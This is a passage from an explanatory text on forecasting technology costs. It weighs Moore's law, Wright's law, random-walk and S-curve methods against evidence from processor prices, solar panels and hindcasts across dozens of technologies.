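where P is a processor's list price, S is its score on standard performance tests, and D is 1 in the second year and 0 in the first. The price of a processor of constant quality then changes by exp(δ) − 1. They preferred to use prices only from each model's first year on sale, in case Intel was giving secret discounts on older ones. They also tried using all prices, and replacing the test score with technical features such as clock speed and number of cores.

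| Index | Yearly fall, 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Test scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Official matched-model index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

All four methods agree up to 2004, while clock speed, performance and list prices moved together. After that, analysts using the same price lists can find either that progress continued steadily or that it collapsed, depending on the method.

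Flamm used more technical features and all available prices, and found that prices fell 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004 but only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He objects that test scores leave out features that affect what a processor costs to make or what buyers will pay for it. In a simulated market where the true price drop was $10, a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a drop of $75. He also cites work by Sawyer and So, who added technical features to a regression like that of Byrne and colleagues and found a much slower decline. Intel sells most units of a processor after its first year, so first-year prices give weight to models that few people have bought yet.

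Byrne and colleagues argue strongly against using technical features to measure quality. Their version included seven features, but the quality it measured closely tracked clock speed, so it missed most of the gains that Intel achieved by other means. They also point out that the average list price of newly introduced processors with test scores fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, before any adjustment for quality. Since performance grew by 29% a year, the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. But the fall in the average list price partly reflects which processors had test scores. Between the early 2000s and the early 2010s, the average launch price of scored models fell from $511 to $210, while that of unscored models only fell from $198 to $170.

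The preferred index also varies much more from year to year than its averages suggest. The yearly estimates behind the 42% range from a 22% fall between 2012 and 2013 to a 64% fall between 2010 and 2011, which accounts for nearly half of the total decline over the four years. The three economists acknowledged a further puzzle, reported in Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. If processors were still getting cheaper so quickly, computers should have been too, but official computer prices were falling slowly. The official 6% is probably too low, because fixed list prices don't reflect the improvement in new models, and the 42% is probably too high for the processors most people bought.

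### Finding a break in the trend

The periods in these tables come from a piecewise fit, which uses different straight lines for different parts of the record. To find a single break, the analyst tries each possible date, fits a line that can change slope at that date, and adds up the squared errors. The date with the smallest total is the estimated break.

Adding a break can never make the fit worse, because the analyst could give both pieces the same slope and recover the original line. In practice it nearly always makes the fit look better. For the product from the first section, whose cost went 100, 90, 84, 74, 67, a single line gives μ = 0.0997. Allowing a break in the third year cuts the squared errors by 52% and suggests that progress accelerated, from μ = 0.089 to μ = 0.110. The forecast cost twenty years later falls from about 9 to about 7. The only evidence for acceleration is that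 the third cost lies 2% above the line. If it had been 82 instead of 84, there would be almost no sign of a break.

Statisticians therefore require a break to improve the fit by a minimum amount. One common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for each extra number the model has to estimate. A break adds two, the new slope and the date, so with 20 years of data it must cut the squared errors by at least 26%. With five years the threshold is just under half, which the doubtful break above would meet. The rule is also too lenient when shocks persist from year to year, because costs then stray from any straight line and can appear to change slope even if the underlying rate is constant.

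A change in measurement can also look like a change in progress. Flamm's growth rates for single-task performance drop from 33% a year before 2005 to 17% afterwards, but the test programs changed around then. Growth on the old programs was still 32% a year from February 2005 to January 2007, while growth on the new ones was 17% from June 2005 onwards. This makes 2005 a doubtful date for the break. Progress may have slowed after 2007, or the new programs may have benefited less from the same chips.

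Real breaks in a trend are hard to recognise while they are happening. The price of memory chips fell by 43% a year from 1980 to 1985, 25% a year from 1985 to 1990 and 17% a year from 1990 to 1995. It then fell by 46% a year from 1995 to 2000, although an analyst in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that the technology was maturing. Flamm attributes much of the earlier slowdown to international trade disputes.

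Intel's delays after 2014 show the opposite mistake. The company had introduced a new generation about every two years for two decades. In 2015 its chief executive said that the interval was now closer to two and a half years, which could have been an ordinary hiccup. The next generation arrived only in late 2019, after more than five years. Intel had expected that generation to cut the cost of a transistor by 41%. Spread over the three and a quarter years to the date originally planned, that is 15% a year, and over the actual wait it is 9.7%. (Flamm gives 21% for the original plan, which does not match the dates in his own table.)

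Changes in the pace of improvement can be hard to date even in hindsight. The industry first dated its switch from three-year to two-year generations to 1995, then revised the date to 1998, but some economists still argue for 1995.

### More researchers and a shared timetable

Keeping the rate steady has also required a large increase in research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They estimate that doubling density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the growth rate has stayed constant, each researcher now contributes about one-eighteenth as much to it. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in productivity as 6.8% a year.

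A forecaster who extends the line is therefore assuming that companies will keep adding researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing and productivity continued to fall at 6.8% a year, the growth rate would halve in about ten years. It might take longer if productivity falls because the easier discoveries have already been made, since slower progress would then use up the remaining discoveries more slowly, and productivity would fall more slowly too. In either case, the line would start to bend even though the physics of chips had not changed.

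The forecast may also have helped to make itself true. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, materials, machines and design software from different suppliers at the same time. A supplier gains little by being ready two years before everyone else, and loses customers by being late. Moore's law gave them a common date to aim for. In the early 1990s American chip makers turned it into a formal roadmap, explicitly to speed up progress, which later became international. Generations then began to arrive every two years instead of every three, and Flamm thinks the coordination was responsible.

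The timing supports him, but one acceleration is weak evidence, and Intel had its own reasons to hurry because its manufacturing had fallen behind that of memory makers. A shared target also could not overcome every obstacle. In 2005 Intel expected the industry to move to larger silicon wafers by about 2012, which would have reduced costs again, but no one had introduced them by 2020. To the extent that the roadmap worked, the smooth trend reflects what companies had agreed to attempt and is a weaker guide to how long they could keep it up.

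### Progress in jumps

The records above cover a few kinds of chip. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. For each year and each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the top 1% of that year's products exceeded. They defined the frontier as the best such level up to that year, and counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance.

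These advances came in short bursts. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total logarithmic gain, compared with a third under smooth exponential growth.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. A frontier that records only the best level so far can stay flat or rise, so it will look like a staircase even if the yearly figures only fluctuate around a trend. Choosing periods that begin with a large gain also raises the first year's share. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in about 11% of the yearly observations. If they had occurred independently at that rate, about 89% of episodes would have lasted one year, which is more than M'Hamdi and Jeong observed. They acknowledge that they have not yet compared their results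 with models of smooth progress or of rare random events. The data show that large gains are uncommon and unevenly spaced, but they do not establish that a special mechanism holds progress back and then releases it.

The timing of the jumps was also hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast which capabilities would advance in a given year, first using four facts about each frontier's history, then adding twenty about the products and manufacturers in the market. The additions made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. As with the formula that combined Moore's law and Wright's law, the more flexible model did worse on data not used to fit it.

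A smooth exponential hides these waits, which matter to an engineer who needs a better part next year, but it can still describe the long run well. Suppose a capability quadruples every four years and does not change in between. Its average doubling time is two years, and an exponential drawn through the middle of the steps is never wrong by more than a factor of two. An error that large exceeds the 41% improvement predicted for one year ahead. Over twenty years, the predicted improvement is 1,024-fold, and an error of up to a factor of two makes the forecast at most two years early or late, provided that the jumps keep coming at the same average rate.

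## Solar panel prices: a least-squares line against a random walk

Forecasters who agree that solar panel prices fall exponentially can still disagree about what a panel will cost in ten years. A least-squares forecast extends the fitted line, whereas a random walk with drift applies the average yearly change to the latest price. The two forecasts are similar when the latest price is near the line, but panel prices have moved away from it more than once.

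The usual global price series, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), joins figures from the energy researcher Gregory Nemet for 1975–2003, Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004–2009, and benchmark prices for panels sold in Europe from 2010. It covers the panel but not installation. According to Volewica's blog post *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), the 2024 price was 0.2% of the 1975 price after inflation, a fall of about 12% a year. Joining the sources has little effect on that rate. If European prices were 20% above the world average, the estimate of μ over 49 years would be off by less than 0.004. But a forecast that starts from the latest price would be 20% too high at every horizon.

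### A jump in the final year

Suppose a product's cost falls steadily for four years and then jumps in the fifth, so that its logarithm in years 0 to 5 is 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2.

For the least-squares line, the average year is 2.5 and the average log cost is −0.2. The products of the year and log-cost deviations from these averages add up to −1.0, and the squared year deviations add up to 17.5, so the slope is −1.0/17.5 = −0.057. Year 15 is 12.5 years after the average year, so the forecast log cost is −0.2 − 0.057 × 12.5 = −0.91, which corresponds to 40% of the starting cost.

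For the random walk, the five yearly changes are −0.1 four times and then +0.2, an average of −0.040. Each intermediate cost is added once and subtracted once, so the average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The forecast for year 15 is −0.2 − 0.040 × 10 = −0.6, or 55% of the starting cost.

Slightly less than half of the gap between the forecasts comes from their starting points. In year 5 the line is at −0.34, well below the actual −0.2. The rest comes from their rates, because the jump affects the random walk's rate more than the line's.

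Solar panel prices followed a similar pattern before 2010. In the mid-2000s manufacturers ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, and prices stopped falling and rose for a while. They then dropped steeply as new polysilicon plants opened. A forecaster in 2008 had to decide whether the higher price would last. The table shows how much that decision changes the forecast in the example, with each cost as a percentage of the cost in year 0.

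| | Year 6 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the least-squares line | 67% | 40% |
| Forecast from the random walk | 79% | 55% |
| Outcome if the shock fades and cost returns to its old path | 55% | 22% |
| Outcome if the shock lasts and log cost then falls by 0.1 a year | 74% | 30% |
| Outcome if the shock lasts and log cost then falls by 0.04 a year | 79% | 55% |

If the shock fades, as the polysilicon shortage did, the line is more accurate for both years. If the shock lasts, the random walk is more accurate for year 6 because it starts from the right level, but for year 15 it is more accurate only if log cost falls by less than about 0.056 a year after the jump.

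That last result depends on the first four changes being so regular that the jump looks like an outlier. Real records are rarely that regular. When shocks of similar size occur every year and are all permanent, each yearly change is an equally good, independent estimate of the rate. Over many such series, the average of the yearly changes has a smaller error than the slope of the least-squares line.

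### How the error grows with the horizon

The random walk also shows how far wrong a forecast is likely to be. Let y be log cost, μ the true annual improvement rate and n a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K:

y(t) = y(t−1) − μ + n(t)

A forecaster estimates the rate from m yearly changes and calls the estimate μ̂. Over a horizon of τ years, cost actually moves from y to y − μτ plus the sum of τ new shocks, while the forecast is y − μ̂τ. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

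error = (μ̂ − μ)τ + sum of τ future shocks

The future shocks are independent and each has variance K², so their sum has variance K²τ. The estimated rate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the rate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add up:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from new shocks. The error in the estimated rate contributes as much as the shocks at τ = m, and more at longer horizons.

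For solar panels, K is roughly 0.15. With m = 30 yearly changes and a horizon of τ = 20 years, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 13.3) = 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.87. This is an error in the logarithm of cost, so one standard deviation is a factor of exp(0.87), or about 2.4. If μ̂ = 0.10, the median forecast is that cost will fall to 14% of its present level in twenty years, with roughly a two-in-three chance that it will be between 6% and 32%. With only five yearly changes, one standard deviation would be a factor of 4.5.

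The usual least-squares interval is far narrower. If s is the typical distance of the points from the line and N the number of points, the textbook variance of a forecast for time x is

s²·[1 + 1/N + (x − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)²]

This formula assumes that each year's deviation from the line is independent of the previous year's. If shocks persist, it understates the forecast's uncertainty for two reasons. First, prices wander slowly, so a line fitted afterwards passes close to them and s is small. Second, the formula treats next decade's price as one more point scattered around the line, although the price could have wandered much farther away by then.

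If 31 yearly prices follow a random walk with K = 0.15, s is typically about 0.22. The textbook formula then gives a standard error of 0.27 for a forecast twenty years ahead, or a factor of 1.3. The line's true standard error is about 0.98, a factor of 2.7, which is somewhat worse than the random walk's factor of 2.4.

Conversely, a random-walk forecast can overstate uncertainty. If prices scatter independently around a fixed line by about 10%, a random-walk forecast over the same horizon will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.2, but its error formula gives a factor of 2.3. An investor who relied on that interval would pay for flexibility they didn't need.

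### Why a short record cannot settle the matter

Statisticians use unit root tests to check whether shocks persist, but Farmer and Lafond point out that most technology records are much too short for these tests to work. Many records have only 15 or 20 points.

Suppose 85% of each shock survives into the following year. Only 4% is left after twenty years, so the least-squares line is the right model in the long run. But with 15 yearly observations, the standard error of an estimate of that 85% is about 14 percentage points, so the forecaster cannot distinguish it from 100%, at which shocks never fade. Fitting a trend to the same few points weakens the test further.

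Farmer and Lafond therefore chose between the models by how well they forecast. They found that the random walk was more accurate on average than the trend line, especially at short horizons. We would expect this if most shocks last at least a few years, since the trend line's forecast does not start from the latest price, but the result does not prove that shocks are permanent.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

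A single technology's cost record gives few independent tests of an error formula, particularly at long horizons, so Farmer and Lafond tested theirs on many technologies. They began with 66 cost records for chemicals, electronics, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, which left 53.

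For each technology, they took every possible past year as a starting point, estimated the rate and K from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Five changes are very few for a practical forecast, but a short window leaves more years to forecast. When they lengthened the window to as many as 16 changes, the errors shrank about as much as expected if rates were constant. This suggests that forecasters should generally use the longest record they have.

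Errors for computer memory and for milk are not directly comparable, because memory prices fluctuate much more. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the estimated K for that technology. Because K is itself an estimate, the expected square of this ratio is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)]·(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5 the first factor is 2, so not knowing K doubles the expected squared error.

The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, a tendency for a year of unusually fast progress to follow another. They replaced the single shock with

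n(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

where v is a new independent shock each year and θ is the share of it that arrives a year late. A positive θ makes shocks reinforce each other, so that costs stray farther over long periods than the yearly fluctuations suggest. With θ = 0.63, the errors matched the predictions well at nearly every horizon from one to twenty years. In the example with K = 0.15, the correction widens one standard deviation after twenty years from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.2.

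The size of this correction is a little suspicious, because yearly averaging explains only part of it. The records contain yearly averages, which creates some autocorrelation. A price rise in December barely affects that year's average but fully affects the next. For a pure random walk, averaging alone would produce θ = 0.27. Farmer and Lafond also obtained an average of 0.27 when they estimated θ separately for each technology, leaving out eight unreliable estimates. They got 0.63 by choosing the value that best reproduced the forecast errors, and the lower value failed their statistical tests. The difference may come from something the model leaves out, such as improvement rates that change over time. Whatever the cause, the correction makes the intervals realistic for this collection of technologies, but it gives less reason to trust them for a technology of a different kind.

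Farmer and Lafond divided each error by K and by the growth in error expected at its horizon. The scaled errors for every technology and horizon should then have followed one bell-shaped curve, a Student t distribution, and they did so closely. Farmer and Lafond call this a collapse, because thousands of errors of very different sizes fall onto the same curve. A forecaster can therefore use past errors for polyethylene and televisions to judge the reliability of a solar forecast. The forecaster still estimates the rate and volatility from the solar record, but uses the other technologies to estimate how often outcomes differ from such forecasts by a given amount. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

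Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was about 0.02 + 0.76μ, so a technology that improves at 0.05 a year typically has K = 0.06, and one that improves at 0.50 a year has K = 0.40. Solar panels, with μ = 0.10 and K = 0.15, were noisier than most technologies that improve at that rate, partly because their price departed from its trend in the 2000s.

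Farmer and Lafond used the full record to select technologies that were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Their results therefore show how well past rates of improvement predict future costs for technologies that did improve, but are less informative about whether a promising new technology will improve at all.

### Solar against coal and nuclear power

The forecast depends heavily on the estimated rate of change. Over 150 years, for example, the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three, and Farmer and Lafond could not reject the hypothesis that it follows a random walk with no drift. Under that model, the best forecast is the current price, and the expected error grows with each year ahead.

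The cost of fuel limits how cheap coal-fired electricity can become. Fuel makes up about 40% of the electricity's cost, and typical plants turn a third of the energy in coal into electricity. Doubling that efficiency would be extraordinary, yet it would halve the fuel bill only once, while the price of solar panels halves every seven or eight years.

Nuclear costs had tended to rise, so Farmer and Lafond considered even a forecast of constant cost optimistic. Experts had done worse, underestimating American nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades. Extrapolating the past trend would at least have got the direction right.

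The random walk can also give the probability that one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and whose cost had no trend. At μ = 0.10, solar takes ln 3/0.10 = 11 years to catch up, so the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% in 2024. If the competitor's cost stayed constant, the chance would rise to about 78% by 2033. It would approach certainty only slowly, because the uncertainty about solar's price also grows.

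### How the solar forecast has fared

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when solar panels cost $0.82 a watt, and forecast that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Ten years into the forecast, its median for 2023 works out to about $0.34 a watt in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer give the actual price as about $0.26, which is 23% lower. The forecast was somewhat too pessimistic, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. This is an easy test to pass, since any price between $0.16 and $0.70 would have been within one standard deviation.

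Part of the fall may also be temporary. PV Tech's *IRENA*, an article in the solar trade press, describes a surplus of panels in Europe so large that local manufacturers were struggling to get started. The global series uses European prices, so if the surplus disappears, a random walk from the latest price will have started too low, the reverse of the polysilicon problem. Prices also rose temporarily during and after the Covid pandemic, according to Volewica, but by 2024 they were 30% below their 2020 level.

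Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar deployment, offered only as a rough extrapolation without error bars, has done much worse. Solar energy use had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and total energy use by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar would supply about 8% of the world's energy in 2025 and 20% in 2027. Volewica puts solar's actual share in 2025 at 8.7% of electricity. Electricity generation uses about 40% of the world's primary energy, so solar's share of the total is equivalent to only about 3.5%.

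Panel prices thus fell slightly faster than forecast during a decade when deployment grew more slowly than before. Under Wright's law, slower growth in deployment should have slowed the fall in prices. This slightly favours Moore's law, but a surplus of panels could have produced the same result, and one decade of data on one technology is not enough to decide between the two laws.

### Solar electricity in 2050

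The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more over the next few decades, because the growth of solar must slow down. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast solar's levelised cost of electricity, which is the average cost per unit generated over a plant's life, including installation and financing as well as panels. Their median forecast for 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law.

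They calculated the $8 from experience curves, assuming that deployment keeps growing by 30% a year. At a constant growth rate, Sahal's equivalence makes this the same as a forecast from Moore's law. Deployment cannot keep growing that fast until 2050, so anyone who believes that cost falls with production must replace the 30% with a realistic forecast. The $8 is still acceptable to someone who believes that cost falls with time.

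The $8 still implies a slower decline than a simple extension of the past would. The cost of building a solar plant has fallen by 12% a year since 1975. Solar electricity cost $97 per megawatt-hour in 2022, as an unweighted average across countries, and would have to fall by 8.5% a year to reach $8 by 2050.

An outdated starting cost can cause more error in a forecast than the wrong law. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts for American solar plants in 2040 with scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. About 85% of the scenarios had higher costs than the median forecast. Most of these scenarios had started from a cost for 2020 that was already too high. When Baumgärtner and Farmer rescaled them to the actual 2020 cost, only 25% remained above the median.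 The modellers had assumed reasonable rates of improvement but applied them to old prices.

### Forecasting deployment with S-curves

A forecast from Wright's law needs a deployment path that eventually levels off. The usual choice is an S-curve. If Y is the amount of a technology in use, L its eventual ceiling and k its early growth rate, a common family of S-curves follows

dY/dt = kY·[1 − (Y/L)^β]

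When Y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As Y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve, which is symmetric and grows fastest in absolute terms at half its ceiling. A smaller β makes growth slow down earlier and more gradually.

Early data show almost no sign of the later slowdown, so the ceiling is very hard to estimate. Wagenvoort (2026) shows in the doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves* that the estimates are mostly too low. Wagenvoort simulated logistic growth 10,000 times with a known ceiling and a modest amount of noise, then fitted curves to the early part of each series. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 40% of the true one. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. The estimates of the growth rate and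 the amount of noise, which are visible in any stretch of the curve, were about right.

This was the result when the fitting method matched the noise in the data. With ordinary least squares on the unlogged values, the median estimate was better, at about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. Such fits often predict that growth is about to end, and occasionally that it will continue almost indefinitely.

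Wagenvoort's correction relies on the growth rate and noise, which the fit gets right. He simulates new curves with these estimates, measures how far fits to the curves fall short of the known ceiling, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. For solar capacity, this gives about 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, nearly five times the 2024 level. He presents this as an illustration, and the correction works only if the real noise resembles the simulated noise.

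If a forecaster sets the ceiling on cumulative production too low, Wright's law will overestimate the final cost. With solar's exponent of 0.38, a ceiling at 40% of the true value makes the forecast of the final panel price about 42% too high, since 2.5^0.38 ≈ 1.42.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, drew on 120 technologies that had already completed their growth, from canals to mobile phones. They found that the technologies' S-curves had remarkably similar shapes. A curve with β = 2/3, which grows fastest at 46% of its ceiling, described them well. For each new forecast, they used the growth rates and noise levels from the whole collection as starting assumptions, which they could revise using the new technology's own data. In hindcasts that began when a technology was at 5% of its ceiling, the median forecast was typically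 within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead.

Their median forecast is that solar will generate about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with a 90% interval of 18 to 290. Solar generated about 1.9 petawatt-hours in 2024, and 85 is similar to all the useful energy the world consumes in a year today. They conclude that even the most ambitious scenarios from the IPCC and the International Energy Agency are too pessimistic about solar.

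There are reasons for caution about the forecast. The collection favours successes because a technology could enter it only if it had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling. The method uses only past deployment and sets no limit on energy demand, so the interval can extend to more than three times today's useful energy. Farmer and Lafond observe that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based on production alone would have been far too optimistic, because what stopped its growth was not yet visible in the data.

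Other researchers doubt that energy technologies follow a universal curve closely enough for forecasting. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) divide growth into phases and measure each one separately. In their hindcasts, these measures forecast better than fitted S-curve parameters. They also found that peak growth in leading countries gives a reliable upper bound for world growth. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) argues that S-curves are regularities in data and do not cause growth to slow. He also warns against treating stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. This warning applies here because Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast yearly output, while Wright's law uses cumulative production.

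Solar generation and cumulative panel production grow roughly in proportion while most panels ever made are still working, so a rough calculation can use generation in place of production. If generation grows from 1.9 to 85 petawatt-hours, a factor of 45, Wright's law with an exponent of 0.38 puts the panel price in 2050 at 45^(−0.38), or 24%, of its 2024 level. The low end of the deployment forecast gives 43% and the high end 15%. Because the exponent is small, a sixteenfold range in deployment produces less than a threefold range in price.

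Moore's law with μ = 0.10 gives 7% for the same year, about a third of the median under Wright's law. This gap is wider than the one Baumgärtner and Farmer found for electricity, so their result depends on the deployment scenarios they chose and on costs other than panels. The gap is still smaller than the uncertainty within either forecast. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula with its autocorrelation correction, one standard deviation for panel prices in 2050 is a factor of nearly four.

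## Dozens of technologies: which formula forecasts best?

Solar panels and computer chips are famous because they improved so quickly, which makes them a risky basis for choosing a forecasting formula. A fairer test needs many products, including ordinary ones. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies. According to MIT News, these included aluminium, manganese, beer, computers, solar cells, aircraft and cars.

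Nagy and colleagues used every record they could find that covered at least ten consecutive years, gave both production and cost or price, and kept the same unit throughout. The longest ran for 39 years. Quality could change even when the unit did not, since a transistor on a modern chip performs very differently from one sold singly decades ago, but they accepted this crudeness to get a large sample. Bill Gates had called exponential improvement rare and blamed information technology for spoiling people's expectations. The study found that information technologies improved faster than other products but followed the same kind of curve.

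### Six formulas

Let c be the cost in year t, q the production during year t, and z the cumulative production through the end of that year. Each formula sets log c equal to a constant k minus one or two terms.

| Formula | log c | What lowers cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | k − μt | Time |
| Wright | k − b·log z | All production so far |
| Lagged Wright | k − b·log(z − q) | All production up to the previous year |
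| Goddard | k − s·log q | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | k − s·log q − b·log(z − q) | This year's production and all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | k − ht − b·log z | Time and all production so far |

Goddard argued in 1982 that costs fall purely because of economies of scale, so under his formula a drop in output raises cost. With s = 0.322, a 20% fall in annual production makes each unit 7% more expensive, whereas under Wright's law cost would still fall slightly. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large chemical producer in 2000, and the formula named after them combines past experience with current scale. They doubted that the firm learned much from experience itself, and thought that experience led managers to expect more output in future, which made research into cheaper production more worthwhile.

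These explanations differ, but the formulas are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily. If z grows at rate g, the previous year's total was z·exp(−g), so this year's production is

q = z·[1 − exp(−g)]

When production grows steadily at g = 0.30, annual production is always 26% of cumulative production. The logarithms of q, z and z − q then differ only by constants, which are absorbed into k when the formulas are fitted. By Sahal's equivalence, log z is also linear in time. All six formulas therefore make the same forecast, and their forecasts can differ only when production grows irregularly.

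### The hindcasts and their errors

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues treated a past year as the present, fitted each formula by least squares to the earlier data, and forecast the later costs in the record. They extended the fitted line rather than starting from the latest cost, because this gave more stable errors. They measured each error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast costs.

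After they dropped Nordhaus's formula for its erratic forecasts, they had 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each of the other five. These are far from independent. Forecasts of a 1995 cost made in 1985 and 1986 use almost the same data and miss the same surprises. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for correlation between neighbouring forecasts:

√|error| = (α + α_d) + (β + β_d)·τ + noise

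Here τ is the forecast horizon in years, α and β describe the formula, and α_d and β_d describe how far technology d departs from the average. Fitting every formula to every technology separately would have required 620 numbers. Treating the departures as random draws from one bell-shaped distribution reduced this to 16.

They chose the square root because it made the errors fit a straight line better than the other transformations they tried. No theory of technological progress predicts a square root.

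For all five formulas, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. This is the source of the finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly at about 2.5% a year. It does not mean that a forecast becomes 2.5% less accurate each year. To recover an error in cost, one must square the root and then raise 10 to that power. With α = 0.17 and β = 0.025, the typical errors are roughly:

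| Horizon | Square root of log error | Log error | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.195 | 0.038 | 1.09 |
| 5 years | 0.295 | 0.087 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 0.420 | 0.176 | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 0.670 | 0.449 | 2.8 |
| 30 years | 0.920 | 0.846 | 7.0 |

Forecasts therefore become less reliable slowly at first and then quickly. Under this rule the log error eventually grows with the square of the horizon, rather than in proportion to it as in the random-walk formula. The two rules cannot both hold indefinitely, and few records are long enough to show which one fails.

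The choice of technology affects the error much more than the choice of formula. At twenty years, the typical error ranges from a factor of 2.6 for the formula with the lowest β to 3.4 for the one with the highest. Across technologies, it ranges from about 1.2 to nearly 9. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the most predictable.

As an illustration, Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data for 1977–2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The 2020 forecast looks too optimistic, since Baumgärtner and Farmer give an unweighted average across countries of 9.7 cents for 2022.

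### A narrow win for Wright's law

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula had significantly larger errors than the others at short horizons. The errors of the formula from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law, its lagged version or Goddard's formula. Moore's law also did worse relative to Wright's law at long horizons, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

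Nagy and colleagues interpret the poor short-term forecasts from Goddard's formula as evidence of learning beyond economies of scale, since cumulative production evidently contains information that annual production does not. But year-to-year fluctuations in annual production could also explain the poor forecasts, because Goddard's formula turns each fluctuation into a change in forecast cost. It would do worse than a formula based on a smooth variable even if cost depended only on time. Its reasonably good forecasts at longer horizons are also weak evidence for economies of scale, because annual and cumulative production grew together.

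### Why extra variables made forecasts worse

Nordhaus's combined formula becomes Moore's law when b = 0 and Wright's law when h = 0. A least-squares fit of it therefore always matches the past at least as closely as either law alone. Its forecasts were less accurate because production usually rises over time, which makes the effects of time and production hard to separate.

If time and log z have a correlation of r, the standard error of each coefficient is larger by a factor of

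1/√(1 − r²)

than it would be if they were uncorrelated. In the wartime labour data r was 0.81, which gives a factor of 1.7. Smooth exponential growth can easily produce r = 0.99, which gives a factor of 7. With ten or twenty noisy observations, the split between time and production is then close to arbitrary.

The errors in the two coefficients cancel as long as production keeps growing at its old rate. In the earlier example, where cost falls at 0.095 a year and cumulative production grows at 0.30, the true values were b = 0.15 and h = 0.05. But b = 1 and h = −0.205 would fit a smooth record just as well, and a few unusual years could make the regression produce values close to those. If growth in cumulative production then drops to 0.15, the true values imply that cost falls to 48% of its present level in ten years, while the mistaken ones imply that it rises by 73%.

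The formula from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen has the same weakness, because this year's production and earlier production usually rise together. Nagy and colleagues blamed the formula's poor long-range forecasts on its extra coefficient.

A formula can forecast less accurately than others even if it is true. The wartime evidence suggested that time and production both lower costs, as Nordhaus's formula assumes. A simpler formula that wrongly omits one of them can forecast better, because a short record is enough to estimate its single rate.

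### Wright's law in yearly changes

Lafond and colleagues ran a second contest, published in 2018, on 51 technologies. They began with the 53 improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond had used to test the random walk. They then removed DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production was not growing. Instead of fitting a line to the levels of cost and production, they related yearly changes:

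Δlog c = −b·Δlog z + shock

Unlike the wartime regression, this one has no constant, so it attributes the whole average decline in cost to production. Shocks persist, and each forecast starts from the latest cost. The least-squares estimate is

b = −Σ(Δlog z·Δlog c) / Σ(Δlog z)²

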